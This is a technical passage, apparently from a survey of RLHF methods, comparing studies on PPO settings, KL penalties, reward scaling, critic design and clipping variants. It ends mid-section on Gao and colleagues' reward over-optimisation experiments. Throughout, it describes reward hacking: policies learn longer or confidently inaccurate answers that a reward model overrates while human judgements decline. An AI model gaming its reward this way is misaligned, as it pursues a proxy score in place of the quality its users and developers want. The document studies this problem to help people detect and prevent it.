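Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They started with about 3 million posts and kept 123,169 that passed their quality filters and had human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Hired labellers, whom the researchers trained closely, compared 64,832 pairs of summaries. On one subset of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

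Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The PPO policies had learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 points, but the rate for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy was still about 65%.

These results support the recipe as a whole but don't show which parts of it mattered. They also can't show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations, because the researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent set of demonstrations.

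Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used the same learning rate for every model size and training stage, and ran everything with four random seeds. The two larger sizes beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. At the smallest size, two of the four runs collapsed into the unspaced text described earlier, with the same settings as the larger models.

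This failure is probably due more to the reward models than to PPO. The table gives their accuracy on human comparisons and their agreement with GPT-3.5, which also judged the final summaries.

| Reward model size | Accuracy on human comparisons | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The smallest reward model disagreed with the judge more often than it agreed, so a policy that scored higher on the reward model could easily get a lower rating from the judge. But the policy, critic and reward model all increased in size together, both in this study and in the original. Training a 1-billion-parameter policy against the largest reward model would have separated the effect of a better reward from that of a more capable policy.

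Stiennon and colleagues varied the reward model on its own, but measured only its accuracy. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Accuracy doesn't fully predict how well PPO will work. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, found that a reward model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave poor results when they started it from the 200-step model.

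### The level and scale of the reward

Subtracting the critic's predictions removes the overall level of the scores from PPO's updates, but the level still matters if training also uses a fixed score, such as the −1 that Huang and colleagues give to summaries without an end-of-text token. They first shift the reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries average 0, as the original study did. Without this shift, most complete summaries might score below −1, and the policy would get a higher score by never ending its summaries.

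Even with the shift, the penalty for leaving a summary unfinished is mild. The reward models' scores had standard deviations between 1.4 and 1.9, so an unfinished summary scores only 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations below the average human-written one.

Unfinished answers can also come from a mistake in supervised fine-tuning. Many developers use the end-of-text token as padding. Because the software leaves padding out of the loss, it also leaves out the token that ends each answer, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues use a separate padding token, and their trained models always end their summaries.

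The ablation varied only reward whitening, which rescales the token rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. Runs with whitening produced shorter summaries, which won fewer comparisons. At equal lengths, summaries were about as good with whitening as without it.

The whitening function may explain the shorter text. It subtracts the average token reward, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the average back. Suppose every summary in a batch has 53 tokens and scores 2, and the KL terms are negligible. The average token reward is 0.038 and the standard deviation is 0.27. Whitening raises the last token's reward to 7.2 and lowers every other token's reward from 0 to −0.10. Each extra token then reduces a summary's total reward, provided that positions after the end of the summary still count as 0. Ten extra tokens reduce it by the same amount as losing 0.27 points of the original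 score.

Zheng and colleagues tested other ways to rescale rewards while training a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation did not change the training curves. Training became more stable when they normalised the rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and then clipped them to a narrow range.

A clipping limit of 0.3 is very strict. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, 76% of answers get exactly +0.3 or −0.3, so the reward mostly indicates whether an answer is above or below average. A greatly overrated answer then gets no more reward than a slightly good one. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the largest possible difference between two clipped scores, 0.6, offsets the penalty for only 12 nats of drift.

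Looser limits on the rewards let the policy change more and reach higher rewards late in training, but Zheng and colleagues warn that higher rewards did not mean better answers in human evaluation. Even with a limit of 0.3, divergence and reward kept rising, and they expected the policy to collapse in a longer run. Clipping the advantages had a similar effect. They recommend limiting the rewards loosely and also constraining the policy directly.

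### The strength of the KL penalty

Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies with different KL coefficients and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Weakening the penalty improved the summaries at first. Beyond some point their quality fell while the reward model's scores kept rising, and eventually those scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. One policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model. Its summaries had at most 48 tokens, so the divergence was more than 5 nats per token, and a typical token was over 100 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model.

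This is direct evidence of over-optimisation with human judges, but the point where quality peaked applies only to that reward model. The sweep used an earlier version of the reward model than the main experiments did. To train the final version, the researchers added more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries written by PPO policies. Because its training data included much more PPO-written text, a policy trained against it may have been able to drift further before quality fell.

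They also compared PPO with best-of-n sampling. They report, without figures, that labellers found the two about equally good at the same average reward, although PPO had moved further from the supervised model. Even best-of-2048, the largest version they tried, has a divergence of only 6.6 nats. Since PPO diverged more for the same reward, it had not reached the KL-regularised optimum. For this task the reward was a better guide to quality than the divergence, and comparing the two methods at equal divergence would have favoured best-of-n.

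Later studies differ on how much the penalty matters, but their findings are compatible because they used very different coefficients. Zheng and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.05 critical for long, stable training, and the policy improved its answers with almost no divergence from the supervised model. They contrast this with Anthropic's finding that a coefficient of 0.001 had no significant effect on training. A drift of 50 nats lowers the reward by 2.5 points at a coefficient of 0.05 but by only 0.05 points at 0.001, which the scores from most reward models would easily outweigh.

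A KL coefficient is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. If a developer normalises reward scores from a standard deviation of 1.9 to 1 and keeps β at 0.05, the penalty becomes almost twice as strong relative to the rewards.

An entropy bonus doesn't need a reference model, but in tests by Zheng and colleagues it worked only with careful tuning, and even then had no clear advantage over the KL penalty.

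### Warning signs of collapse

When Zheng and colleagues ran PPO without extra restraints, the training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 did not judge the answers to be better. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model overrated. The loss and the reward gave no sign of this, so the researchers looked for measurements that did. Three changed sharply as the policy collapsed:

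- The KL divergence from the supervised model rose.
- Answers became longer.
- Perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, so a low value means that the policy had become very sure of its next token.

The reward model's mistakes suggest how longer or more confident answers could be favoured. In the Chinese test data, it gave higher scores to longer answers that invented facts. In an English example, a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. One answer was a request for more information, and the other was a confident but inaccurate description. Human labellers preferred the first, but the reward model scored the second higher.

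A developer can use the three measurements to decide when to read samples or pay for a human comparison, but none of them proves collapse. Length and perplexity moved in much the same way early in training under every method Zheng and colleagues tried, including those that later stayed stable. The researchers suggest that this early movement reflects a bias in the reward model.

The final recipe, PPO-max, combines normalised and clipped rewards, a KL penalty, a pretrained critic and several smaller changes. Training with it ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. In English, annotators preferred the PPO-max model's answers to the supervised model's by 62% to 5% on harmlessness prompts and by 44% to 30% on helpfulness prompts, with the rest tied. This comparison shows that the recipe helped as a whole. The evidence for its individual parts comes mainly from training curves on a subset of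 the Chinese data.

PPO also lowered the Chinese model's score on C-Eval, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 52 subjects. Mixing pretraining text into the PPO updates made the drop smaller.

### Starting the critic and the policy

In an ablation by Stiennon and colleagues, using separate networks for the policy and the critic led to a clearly higher reward than using a shared one. Their explanation is that, in a shared network, early critic updates partly destroy what the policy learned in pretraining.

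Huang and colleagues started the critic as a copy of the reward model without testing an alternative. Zheng and colleagues compared this with starting the critic from the supervised model and found similar final results. Training the critic before the policy's first update made more difference, reducing early fluctuations. Zheng and colleagues recommend doing this instead of the usual gradual increase in the learning rate.

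The policy's starting point mattered far more. Without supervised fine-tuning before PPO, the pretrained model lost much of its language ability and earned lower rewards than a policy that had been fine-tuned first.

### Batch size and learning rate

The three studies used quite different settings for the policy's updates.

| Setting | Stiennon and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
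|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 1.3B; 6.7B | 1B; 2.8B; 6.9B | 7B |
| Answers sampled per batch | 512; 256 | 512 | 128 |
| Highest learning rate | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵; 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| KL coefficient | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 in the KL test |

The learning rates differ by a factor of 30, and all three studies reported successful runs. The studies also differed in model, task and reward scale, so the learning rate may still matter. Stiennon and colleagues chose their learning rate using a few trials and a rough extrapolation across model sizes. They also found that PPO worked better when they stored the policy's weights in 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit. At such low learning rates, rounding to 16 bits can erase a small update.

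Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, named three decisive factors for PPO in tests on dialogue and programming: large batches, advantage normalisation, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy during training. Larger batches average out more of the noise in the advantages. The value of advantage normalisation is disputed.

### A reference model that moves

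With a fixed reference model, the KL penalty for every useful change to the policy keeps reducing the reward for the rest of training. If the reference model follows the policy, part of that penalty disappears over time, but the protection against reward model errors also weakens.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, studied a version of this idea. They argue that clipping and the KL penalty increasingly conflict, because fewer policies are close to both the current policy $\pi_t$ and the initial model $\pi_0$ as these two move apart. They replace the usual penalty with

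$$\beta\big[\alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\big],$$

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. They prove that this equals a single penalty towards a blend of the two models, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. Suppose an answer's probability has risen from 0.1 in the initial model to 0.4 in the current policy. The ordinary penalty uses a log-ratio of 1.39 for this answer. At α = 0.5, the new penalty starts the next update with half of that, 0.69.

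They tested two PPO variants with this penalty on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as the judge of 1,000 test answers.

| Method | Average reward | Wins against the initial model | Wins against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Two KL penalties, no clipping | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Two KL penalties and clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

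The gains over standard PPO are too large to come from the choice of 1,000 prompts alone, but the results don't show how much those gains would vary between training runs.

There is also a simpler possible explanation for the higher rewards. With exact optimisation, each update gives a policy proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If the updates continue until the policy stops changing, $\pi_t$ and the new policy are equal, and the equation reduces to

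$$\pi \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}.$$

This is the ordinary KL-regularised optimum with a coefficient of αβ instead of β. In the earlier example with three answers, β = 1 and α = 0.5 would give the good answer a probability of 0.34 after one update and 0.66 in the limit, which is the same limit as ordinary training at β = 0.5. The first penalty, weakened by α, therefore determines the limit, and the second affects how training reaches it.

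A weaker KL penalty alone would raise both the reward and the divergence. He and colleagues also plotted reward against divergence, and both variants earned more reward than standard PPO at the same divergence, with a wider gap at larger divergences. This is better evidence for their method than the average rewards, because it suggests that the variants don't earn more reward just by diverging further.

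They then turn the same objective into a supervised method, which they call DAR. It samples answers from the current policy and weights each one by

$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{A(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Both factors are positive, so DAR is a form of reward-weighted fine-tuning. Unlike a plain supervised loss, it limits drift from the initial model, because the first factor gives less weight to answers that have become more likely than they were in that model. At α = 0.5, an answer that has become four times as likely counts half as much.

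### Symptoms, causes and remedies

The table lists the faults these studies found and the most likely cause of each. Several faults have the same symptoms, so a developer should check the cause before changing the settings.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but judges prefer the answers less | The policy writes text that the reward model overrates | Stop earlier, raise β, or retrain the reward model on comparisons of the new answers |
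| Answers grow longer, perplexity falls and divergence climbs | The policy is settling into a pattern that the reward model favours | Read samples, compare answers of equal length, and add a KL penalty or clip the rewards |
| Some seeds succeed and others collapse with the same settings | The reward model is too weak for the amount of optimisation | Use a better reward model and report several seeds |
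| Many answers never end | The end-of-text token doubles as padding, or complete answers score below the penalty for unfinished ones | Use a separate padding token and check the reward's zero point |
| Answers shorten after a change to reward scaling | Whitening has added a cost per token | Turn whitening off and compare answers of equal length |
| Training fluctuates at the start | The critic can't yet judge partial answers | Train the critic first, with the policy frozen |
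| Reward barely rises and divergence stays near zero | β is too high for the scale of the scores | Lower β or rescale the scores |
| Scores on knowledge tests fall | The policy is losing what it learned in pretraining | Mix pretraining text into the updates |

### How far the findings carry over

Many later papers start from the same recipe, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The PPO baseline in *REBEL* (2024) uses the same batch size, learning rate, KL coefficient, clipping range and number of passes as Huang and colleagues, on the same summarisation task. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) takes its default settings for both PPO and its proposed alternative from the PPO code in TRL, a widely used software library. Such papers show that the recipe runs reliably, but can't show that it is the best one. Defaults chosen for PPO may also handicap a new method.

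Summaries are also much shorter than most chat answers, which affects the choice of KL coefficient because the penalty adds up over tokens while the reward model gives each answer a single score. If the policy drifts by 0.1 nats per token, a coefficient of 0.05 subtracts 0.25 points from the score of a 50-token summary but 2.5 points from that of a 500-token chat answer. A coefficient that works for summaries may therefore keep a chat model too close to its starting point.

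Settings also interact. Zheng and colleagues found that calculating PPO's probability ratio from the reference model, instead of the policy that generated the batch, did little harm by itself. Adding a KL penalty to this change made training more stable but the final policy worse, so measuring only stability would have made the combination look better.

Training on a learned reward can make answers longer or shorter, depending on the reward model. Answers became longer in the summarisation experiments and the Chinese chat model. But Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, report that training on a learned reward made their models less verbose, which helped in later training on reasoning. Their pipeline trains on the learned reward first and then on instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering in separate stages. They separate the stages partly because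 answer lengths and the time needed to check an answer differ so much between these areas that a shared set of hyperparameters is hard to choose, and they tune each stage separately.

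## Ablation studies of clipping and the critic

Selection and reweighting use neither clipping nor a critic, so a weakness in either is a disadvantage of PPO unless developers can fix it. Since 2025, several research groups have tested fixes, mostly on math problems where a verifier checks the answers. Only a few tests used a learned reward.

### Clipping by ratio

Suppose PPO clips probability ratios at 0.8 and 1.2. If a token with a positive advantage rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001, its ratio is 10 and PPO removes its gradient, although less than 0.01% of the total probability has moved. If a token with a negative advantage falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81 and it keeps its gradient, although the other tokens' combined probability has risen from 1% to 20%.

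Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that clipping the probability ratio $\rho_t$ makes PPO too strict with rare tokens and too lenient with common ones. The theory behind PPO limits the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all tokens' probabilities. This distance equals half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over tokens sampled from the old policy. PPO in effect estimates that average from the single token it sampled, and the estimate is very noisy when the vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens.

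Sampling and training usually run on different software, which can add to the noise by computing slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. The ratio between the two probabilities varies a lot for rare tokens, so PPO may clip a token even if training has not changed its probability.

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which replaces the ratio test. DPPO removes a token's gradient if the token's probability has already moved in the direction given by the sign of its advantage and the distribution has changed by more than a threshold. The simplest version measures this change as $|\pi - \pi_{\text{old}}|$ for the sampled token, and another computes a KL divergence after combining all other tokens into one category. The table shows the range within which a token keeps its gradient in either direction.

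| Probability when sampled | PPO, ε = 0.2 | DPPO, change up to 0.15 | DPPO, change up to 0.2 | DPPO, KL up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.000008 to 0.000012 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |

With a threshold of 0.2, DPPO would let the common token's probability fall from 0.99 to 0.80, just as PPO does. In most of their large experiments, Qi and colleagues used this threshold for the simplest version of DPPO, which therefore differed from clipping mainly by giving rare tokens more freedom. The KL version also restrains common tokens more tightly.

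### Which updates cause collapse

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly 100% accuracy on such a small set, so a failure points to a fault in the optimisation. In each iteration, they sampled eight answers to each of 64 problems, calculated advantages from group averages, and took four gradient steps.

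Policy-gradient training with no limit on how much the policy could change eventually collapsed, despite a very low learning rate, while DPPO reached nearly perfect scores. A method with PPO-style clipping also collapsed when its ratio used old probabilities recalculated by the training software instead of those saved during sampling, and DPPO collapsed after the same change. Skipping the recalculation also reduces the computation needed for training by about 25%.

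The researchers then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilise the unlimited method. It was enough to block updates to tokens in answers with negative advantages once a token's probability had fallen by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. Blocking them only after a fall of 0.8 did not prevent collapse.

PPO can lower the probability of bad answers, and this experiment identifies a risk in doing so that selection avoids. It is weaker evidence that DPPO is better than ordinary clipping. A token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 has a ratio of 0.5 or less, so PPO would also have removed its gradient if it used the saved probabilities.

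The evidence that clipping slows learning is more direct. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and switched off clipping for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, which made training much faster. Ordinary clipping had mostly affected tokens with probabilities below 0.15. In a similar run with a larger model, the tokens clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often begin a new step in an argument. Removing both the upper and lower limits for low-probability tokens worked best. Removing only the upper limit helped little. Removing only the lower limit sped up early training, but the policy's output then lost variety and its reward fell.

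They also compared the methods in five larger set-ups, using about 13,000 mathematics problems and models with 8 or 30 billion parameters. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with clipping and scored higher on AIME, a mathematics competition. In one set-up, GRPO with clipping collapsed.

### Limits on whole distributions and whole answers

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, limit the change in the entire next-token distribution without cutting off the gradient. When the new distribution is too far from the old one, measured by KL divergence, their training objective replaces it with

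$$\pi_{\text{proj}} \propto \pi_{\text{old}}^{\,\eta/(\eta+1)}\; \pi^{\,1/(\eta+1)},$$

where η is just large enough to meet the limit. Suppose the old policy gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If η is 1, the replacement gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The gradient passes through this formula, so tokens at the limit continue to affect training. A second term in the loss pulls the policy itself towards the replacement.

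Storing complete distributions would take too much memory, since the vocabulary of a Qwen3 model has about 150,000 tokens, so TROLL keeps only the most likely tokens. On average, 5 to 10 tokens cover 99.999% of the probability.

Becker and colleagues compared TROLL with clipping for several ways of calculating advantages. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems held out from training.

| Source of advantages | Qwen3-8B, clipping | Qwen3-8B, TROLL | Qwen2.5-7B, clipping | Qwen2.5-7B, TROLL |
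|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's critic | 60.2% | 71.5% | 32.4% | 35.3% |
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 33.1% | 38.9% |

On Qwen3-8B, PPO with its critic gave the worst of these results with clipping and the best with TROLL. On Qwen2.5-7B, PPO gained the least from replacing clipping with TROLL. Whether a critic beats group averages can therefore depend on the model and the clipping rule, so it is risky to draw conclusions about critics from a single comparison of PPO with GRPO.

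A limit on each token still lets small changes build up, especially in long answers. If every token in a 500-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times as likely. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases clipping on the product of the ratios from the start of the answer to the current token. Li, Wu and colleagues show that this product corrects exactly for older samples, while PPO's ratio does so only approximately. The permitted divergence grows with the number of tokens so far, and the method uses the geometric mean of the ratios to keep update sizes similar across answer lengths.

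Li and colleagues tested EPIC on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a verifier and group averages, making eight updates on each batch. Averaged over three runs and four mathematics benchmarks, EPIC scored 39.3%, compared with 28.7% for GRPO and 35.5% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit and other changes. In a separate comparison, GRPO with only the higher limit scored 34.0% and EPIC 38.1%. Much of the gap between GRPO and EPIC may therefore come from GRPO's default limit, which they did not tune. They also chose each method's best checkpoint on the same four benchmarks, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high. The comparison did not include DPPO or TROLL.

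### New limits with a learned reward

Qi and colleagues also compared DPPO with GRPO, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general chat prompts, and DPPO raised the reward faster and further for both models. For Qwen3, they checked answer quality on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's.

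| Model | Reward at step 150 | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 69.4% | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 72.2% | 77.1% |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 79.9% | 80.9% |

By step 450, the rewards had risen to 45.2 for GRPO and 70.3 for DPPO. But checkpoints after step 150 did worse on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. A more efficient optimiser may over-optimise the reward after fewer updates, so a developer who changes the clipping rule should not keep the old stopping point.

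Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, tried a more cautious rule, CFPO. It replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty:

$$\rho_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2.$$

In CFPO, for a positive advantage and ε = 0.2, the upward push on the ratio falls to half its initial strength when the ratio reaches 1.1 and to zero at 1.2. Beyond 1.2, the penalty pulls the ratio back, which clipping would not do. Like PPO, CFPO measures change by the ratio, so it also strictly limits changes in the probabilities of rare tokens.

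An ablation compared ordinary clipping with CFPO in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model trained against a learned reward, leaving the rest of the objective unchanged. With leave-one-out advantages (RLOO), answers grew longer as the reward rose under clipping, but their length stayed stable under CFPO. Raw win rates on AlpacaEval were similar, at 18.2% for clipping and 17.1% for CFPO, but the length-adjusted rates were 7.3% and 11.3%. The average score on six tests of general ability fell from 60.3% to 53.1% with clipping and to 57.7% with CFPO.

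Some of this benefit may come from CFPO's slower optimisation. Its reward rose more gradually, and the benchmark comparison did not match the two policies by reward or by divergence from the reference model. Stopping the clipped run earlier might have preserved some of the same abilities.

### How long answers lose the final reward

The critic's main weakness is the one already seen with GAE: in long answers, the final reward has little influence on the advantages of early tokens. Even with λ at 0.99, its weight for a token 1,000 positions before the end is only

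$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004.$$

Two methods from 2025 addressed this. VC-PPO trains the critic before PPO starts and then uses one λ for the critic's targets and another for the policy's advantages. VAPO adds length-adaptive GAE, which sets λ according to the length $L$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The weight of the final reward at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. The table uses α = 0.4.

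| Answer length | Weight with λ = 0.99 | Length-adaptive λ | Weight with that λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 0.975 | 8% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 0.9975 | 8% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically zero | 0.99975 | 8% |

Compared with a fixed λ of 0.99, the adaptive rule relies on the critic more for a 100-token answer and much less for long answers.

### Rebuilding the critic step by step

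In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) combined these ideas with DPPO, which they had helped develop, and added their own changes. They call the recipe BPCO. They developed it using the same small model and the same kind of test with 1,460 solvable problems, now with a critic. Each run lasted 1,500 iterations, and each iteration used 1,024 answers in four parts. They also measured accuracy on AIME 2025 to see whether the policy was overfitting.

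They made the changes one at a time and usually kept the earlier ones:

1. **Replace the clip.** With λ at 1, the reward under ordinary PPO rose and then collapsed. DPPO was stable. Lowering λ to 0.99 made DPPO unstable again, so the researchers kept this value as a harder test for the next changes.
2. **Bound the critic.** A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, but the critic's usual output layer can give any number, and it often predicted values outside this range. An arctangent function now kept predictions between 0 and 1, and the training reward rose close to 1.
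3. **Train the critic on actual results.** With λ below 1, the critic's target partly consists of its own earlier predictions. The new target was simply the final reward, known as a Monte Carlo target. Training became faster and more stable.
4. **Stop normalising the advantages.** The training reward was about the same, but accuracy on AIME improved.
5. **Show the critic the reference answer.** The policy never sees this answer, and users never need the critic. Training sped up, but AIME accuracy peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting. The researchers treat this change as optional and left it out of the last step.
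6. **Adapt λ to the length.** A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest but led to a clear decline on AIME. With λ at 1 there was no such decline, but training was slower. The adaptive rule with α at 0.4 gave the best compromise.

The third step also showed that a critic's explained variance, the share of the variation in its targets that it predicts, can be misleading. Developers often use this measure to check a critic, but it was close to 100% while training was unstable, because the critic was largely predicting its own old output. Explained variance is lower but more informative when measured against the actual rewards.

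Because the changes are cumulative, the test doesn't show how each would work on its own. Bounding the critic, for example, might matter less with λ at 1, where each advantage contains only one prediction. PPO training also doesn't always collapse as it did in the first step. The PPO-max recipe avoided collapse on a learned reward, and PPO with clipping reached 60% in Becker and colleagues' tests.

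### One answer per prompt or sixteen

Qi and colleagues then compared BPCO, which used one answer per prompt, with Dr. GRPO, which used 16. Both methods trained on the same total number of answers, so Dr. GRPO used one-sixteenth as many prompts per iteration. A third method used a critic with Monte Carlo targets and length-adaptive GAE but left the critic's output unbounded and normalised the advantages. All three used DPPO, so the comparison tests only how they calculate advantages.

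On 40,300 mathematics problems, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens, BPCO outperformed both alternatives in training reward and on AIME. It also outperformed the group method on one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and roughly matched it on another. Restoring the critic's unbounded output slowed training and lowered AIME accuracy, while restoring normalisation made only a modest difference.

A fourth test is closer to chat training. A 4-billion-parameter model answered open-ended prompts, and another language model scored the answers against criteria written for each prompt. BPCO learned faster than the group method, which eventually caught up. The other critic-based method finished slightly lower.

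These results show that a critic can work well on long answers, but not that it saves compute, since matching the number of answers leaves out the compute the critic itself uses. BPCO also needs only one answer per prompt, so each batch covers a wider range of prompts, which may explain part of its advantage. This is a real benefit, but it doesn't depend on whether the critic assigns credit correctly within an answer.

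### The dispute over normalising advantages

Xu and colleagues found advantage normalisation decisive for PPO. According to Becker and colleagues, REINFORCE++ normalises advantages over the whole batch to make training more stable. Çağatan and colleagues similarly argue that dividing by the standard deviation within a group helps when the size of rewards differs between problems.

Qi and colleagues call batch normalisation "fundamentally problematic". They mainly object that dividing by the standard deviation stops advantages from shrinking as the policy approaches its best performance. If the policy answers half of all problems correctly and the critic predicts 0.5, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, and normalisation doubles them to 1 and −1. If the policy later answers 99% correctly and the critic predicts 0.99, the advantages are 0.01 and −0.99. The standard deviation is now about 0.1,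 so normalisation multiplies the advantages by ten. Each wrong answer then gets an advantage of about −10, which causes a large update based on noise if the answer was a fluke.

They also object that subtracting the batch mean can turn a small positive advantage negative. But subtracting it can help when the critic is poor. If all the critic's predictions are 0.4 too low, every advantage is 0.4 too high, and subtracting the mean removes the shared error. With an accurate critic and λ at 1, the mean is close to zero, so subtracting it changes little.

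Both sides may therefore be right about their own experiments. Normalisation is more likely to help when the critic is inaccurate or the size of the rewards changes during training. It is more likely to hurt when the critic is accurate and the policy already solves nearly every problem, as in the test with 1,460 problems. Qi and colleagues found a much smaller effect on the larger dataset, where the policy was still improving. Their main objection probably matters less for chat training against a learned reward, where it is rare for every answer to get the maximum score. A direct test would compare training with and without normalisation, using the same critic and a learned reward.

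### Adapting the repairs to an unbounded reward

DPPO, TROLL and EPIC limit the policy's probabilities and make no assumption about the reward, so they should work on chat models unchanged. There is already some direct evidence of this for DPPO. Like clipping, these methods can't replace the KL penalty.

Monte Carlo targets should carry over too. If the token rewards include a KL penalty, the target at each token is the sum of the remaining rewards. For "Cold", "water" and the end-of-text token in the earlier example, the targets would be 1.14, 1.19 and 1.17, compared with 1.10, 1.18 and 1.17 when λ is 0.95. The differences are small because the answer is short.

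Length-adaptive λ requires only the number of tokens in each answer, and it suits chat training because answers range from a few words to several thousand. But α = 0.4 came from a test on mathematics, and the formula gives a negative λ for answers of one or two tokens. Using it for chat would require a minimum value for λ and new tests of α.

Bounding the critic needs more adaptation because BPCO assumes a known reward range, which most reward models don't have. A developer could clip the scores, or pass them through a function that levels off at both ends, and then give the critic the same limits. Either method also limits extreme rewards, which may reduce the damage from overrated answers but makes the very best answers harder to distinguish. The KL penalty has no fixed range either, so it could take the total reward well outside limits chosen for the scores alone. Moving the penalty to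 a separate term in the loss, as GRPO usually does, avoids this.

The scale of the scores also matters when using raw advantages. The Adam optimiser largely compensates for a constant scale by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradients, but it can't correct the balance between the scores and a KL penalty in the loss. Dividing the scores by a constant, such as their standard deviation before training, would set the scale without amplifying noise later in training.

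Giving the critic the reference answer is the change that transfers least well to PPO with a learned reward. An ordinary reward model scores an answer without a reference solution or a list of criteria, so there is usually nothing extra to give the critic.

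## Experiments with a simulated annotator

Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because it takes many judgements throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. Its scores define true quality within the experiment, so they could check at any point whether the answers were really improving.

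### A reward model in place of people

The experiment has five steps:

1. The starting policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. The gold model scores both, and the higher-scoring answer counts as the preferred one.
3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, trains on these comparisons.
4. PPO or best-of-n sampling raises the proxy's score.
5. The gold model scores the resulting answers. These scores have no influence on training.

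The proxy plays the part of the reward model in ordinary RLHF, and over-optimisation begins where the gold score peaks.

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments and 6 billion in a few. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and kept 10% for testing. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and the variance of the gold scores to 1.

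One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and a clear pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

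### The two curves and their peaks

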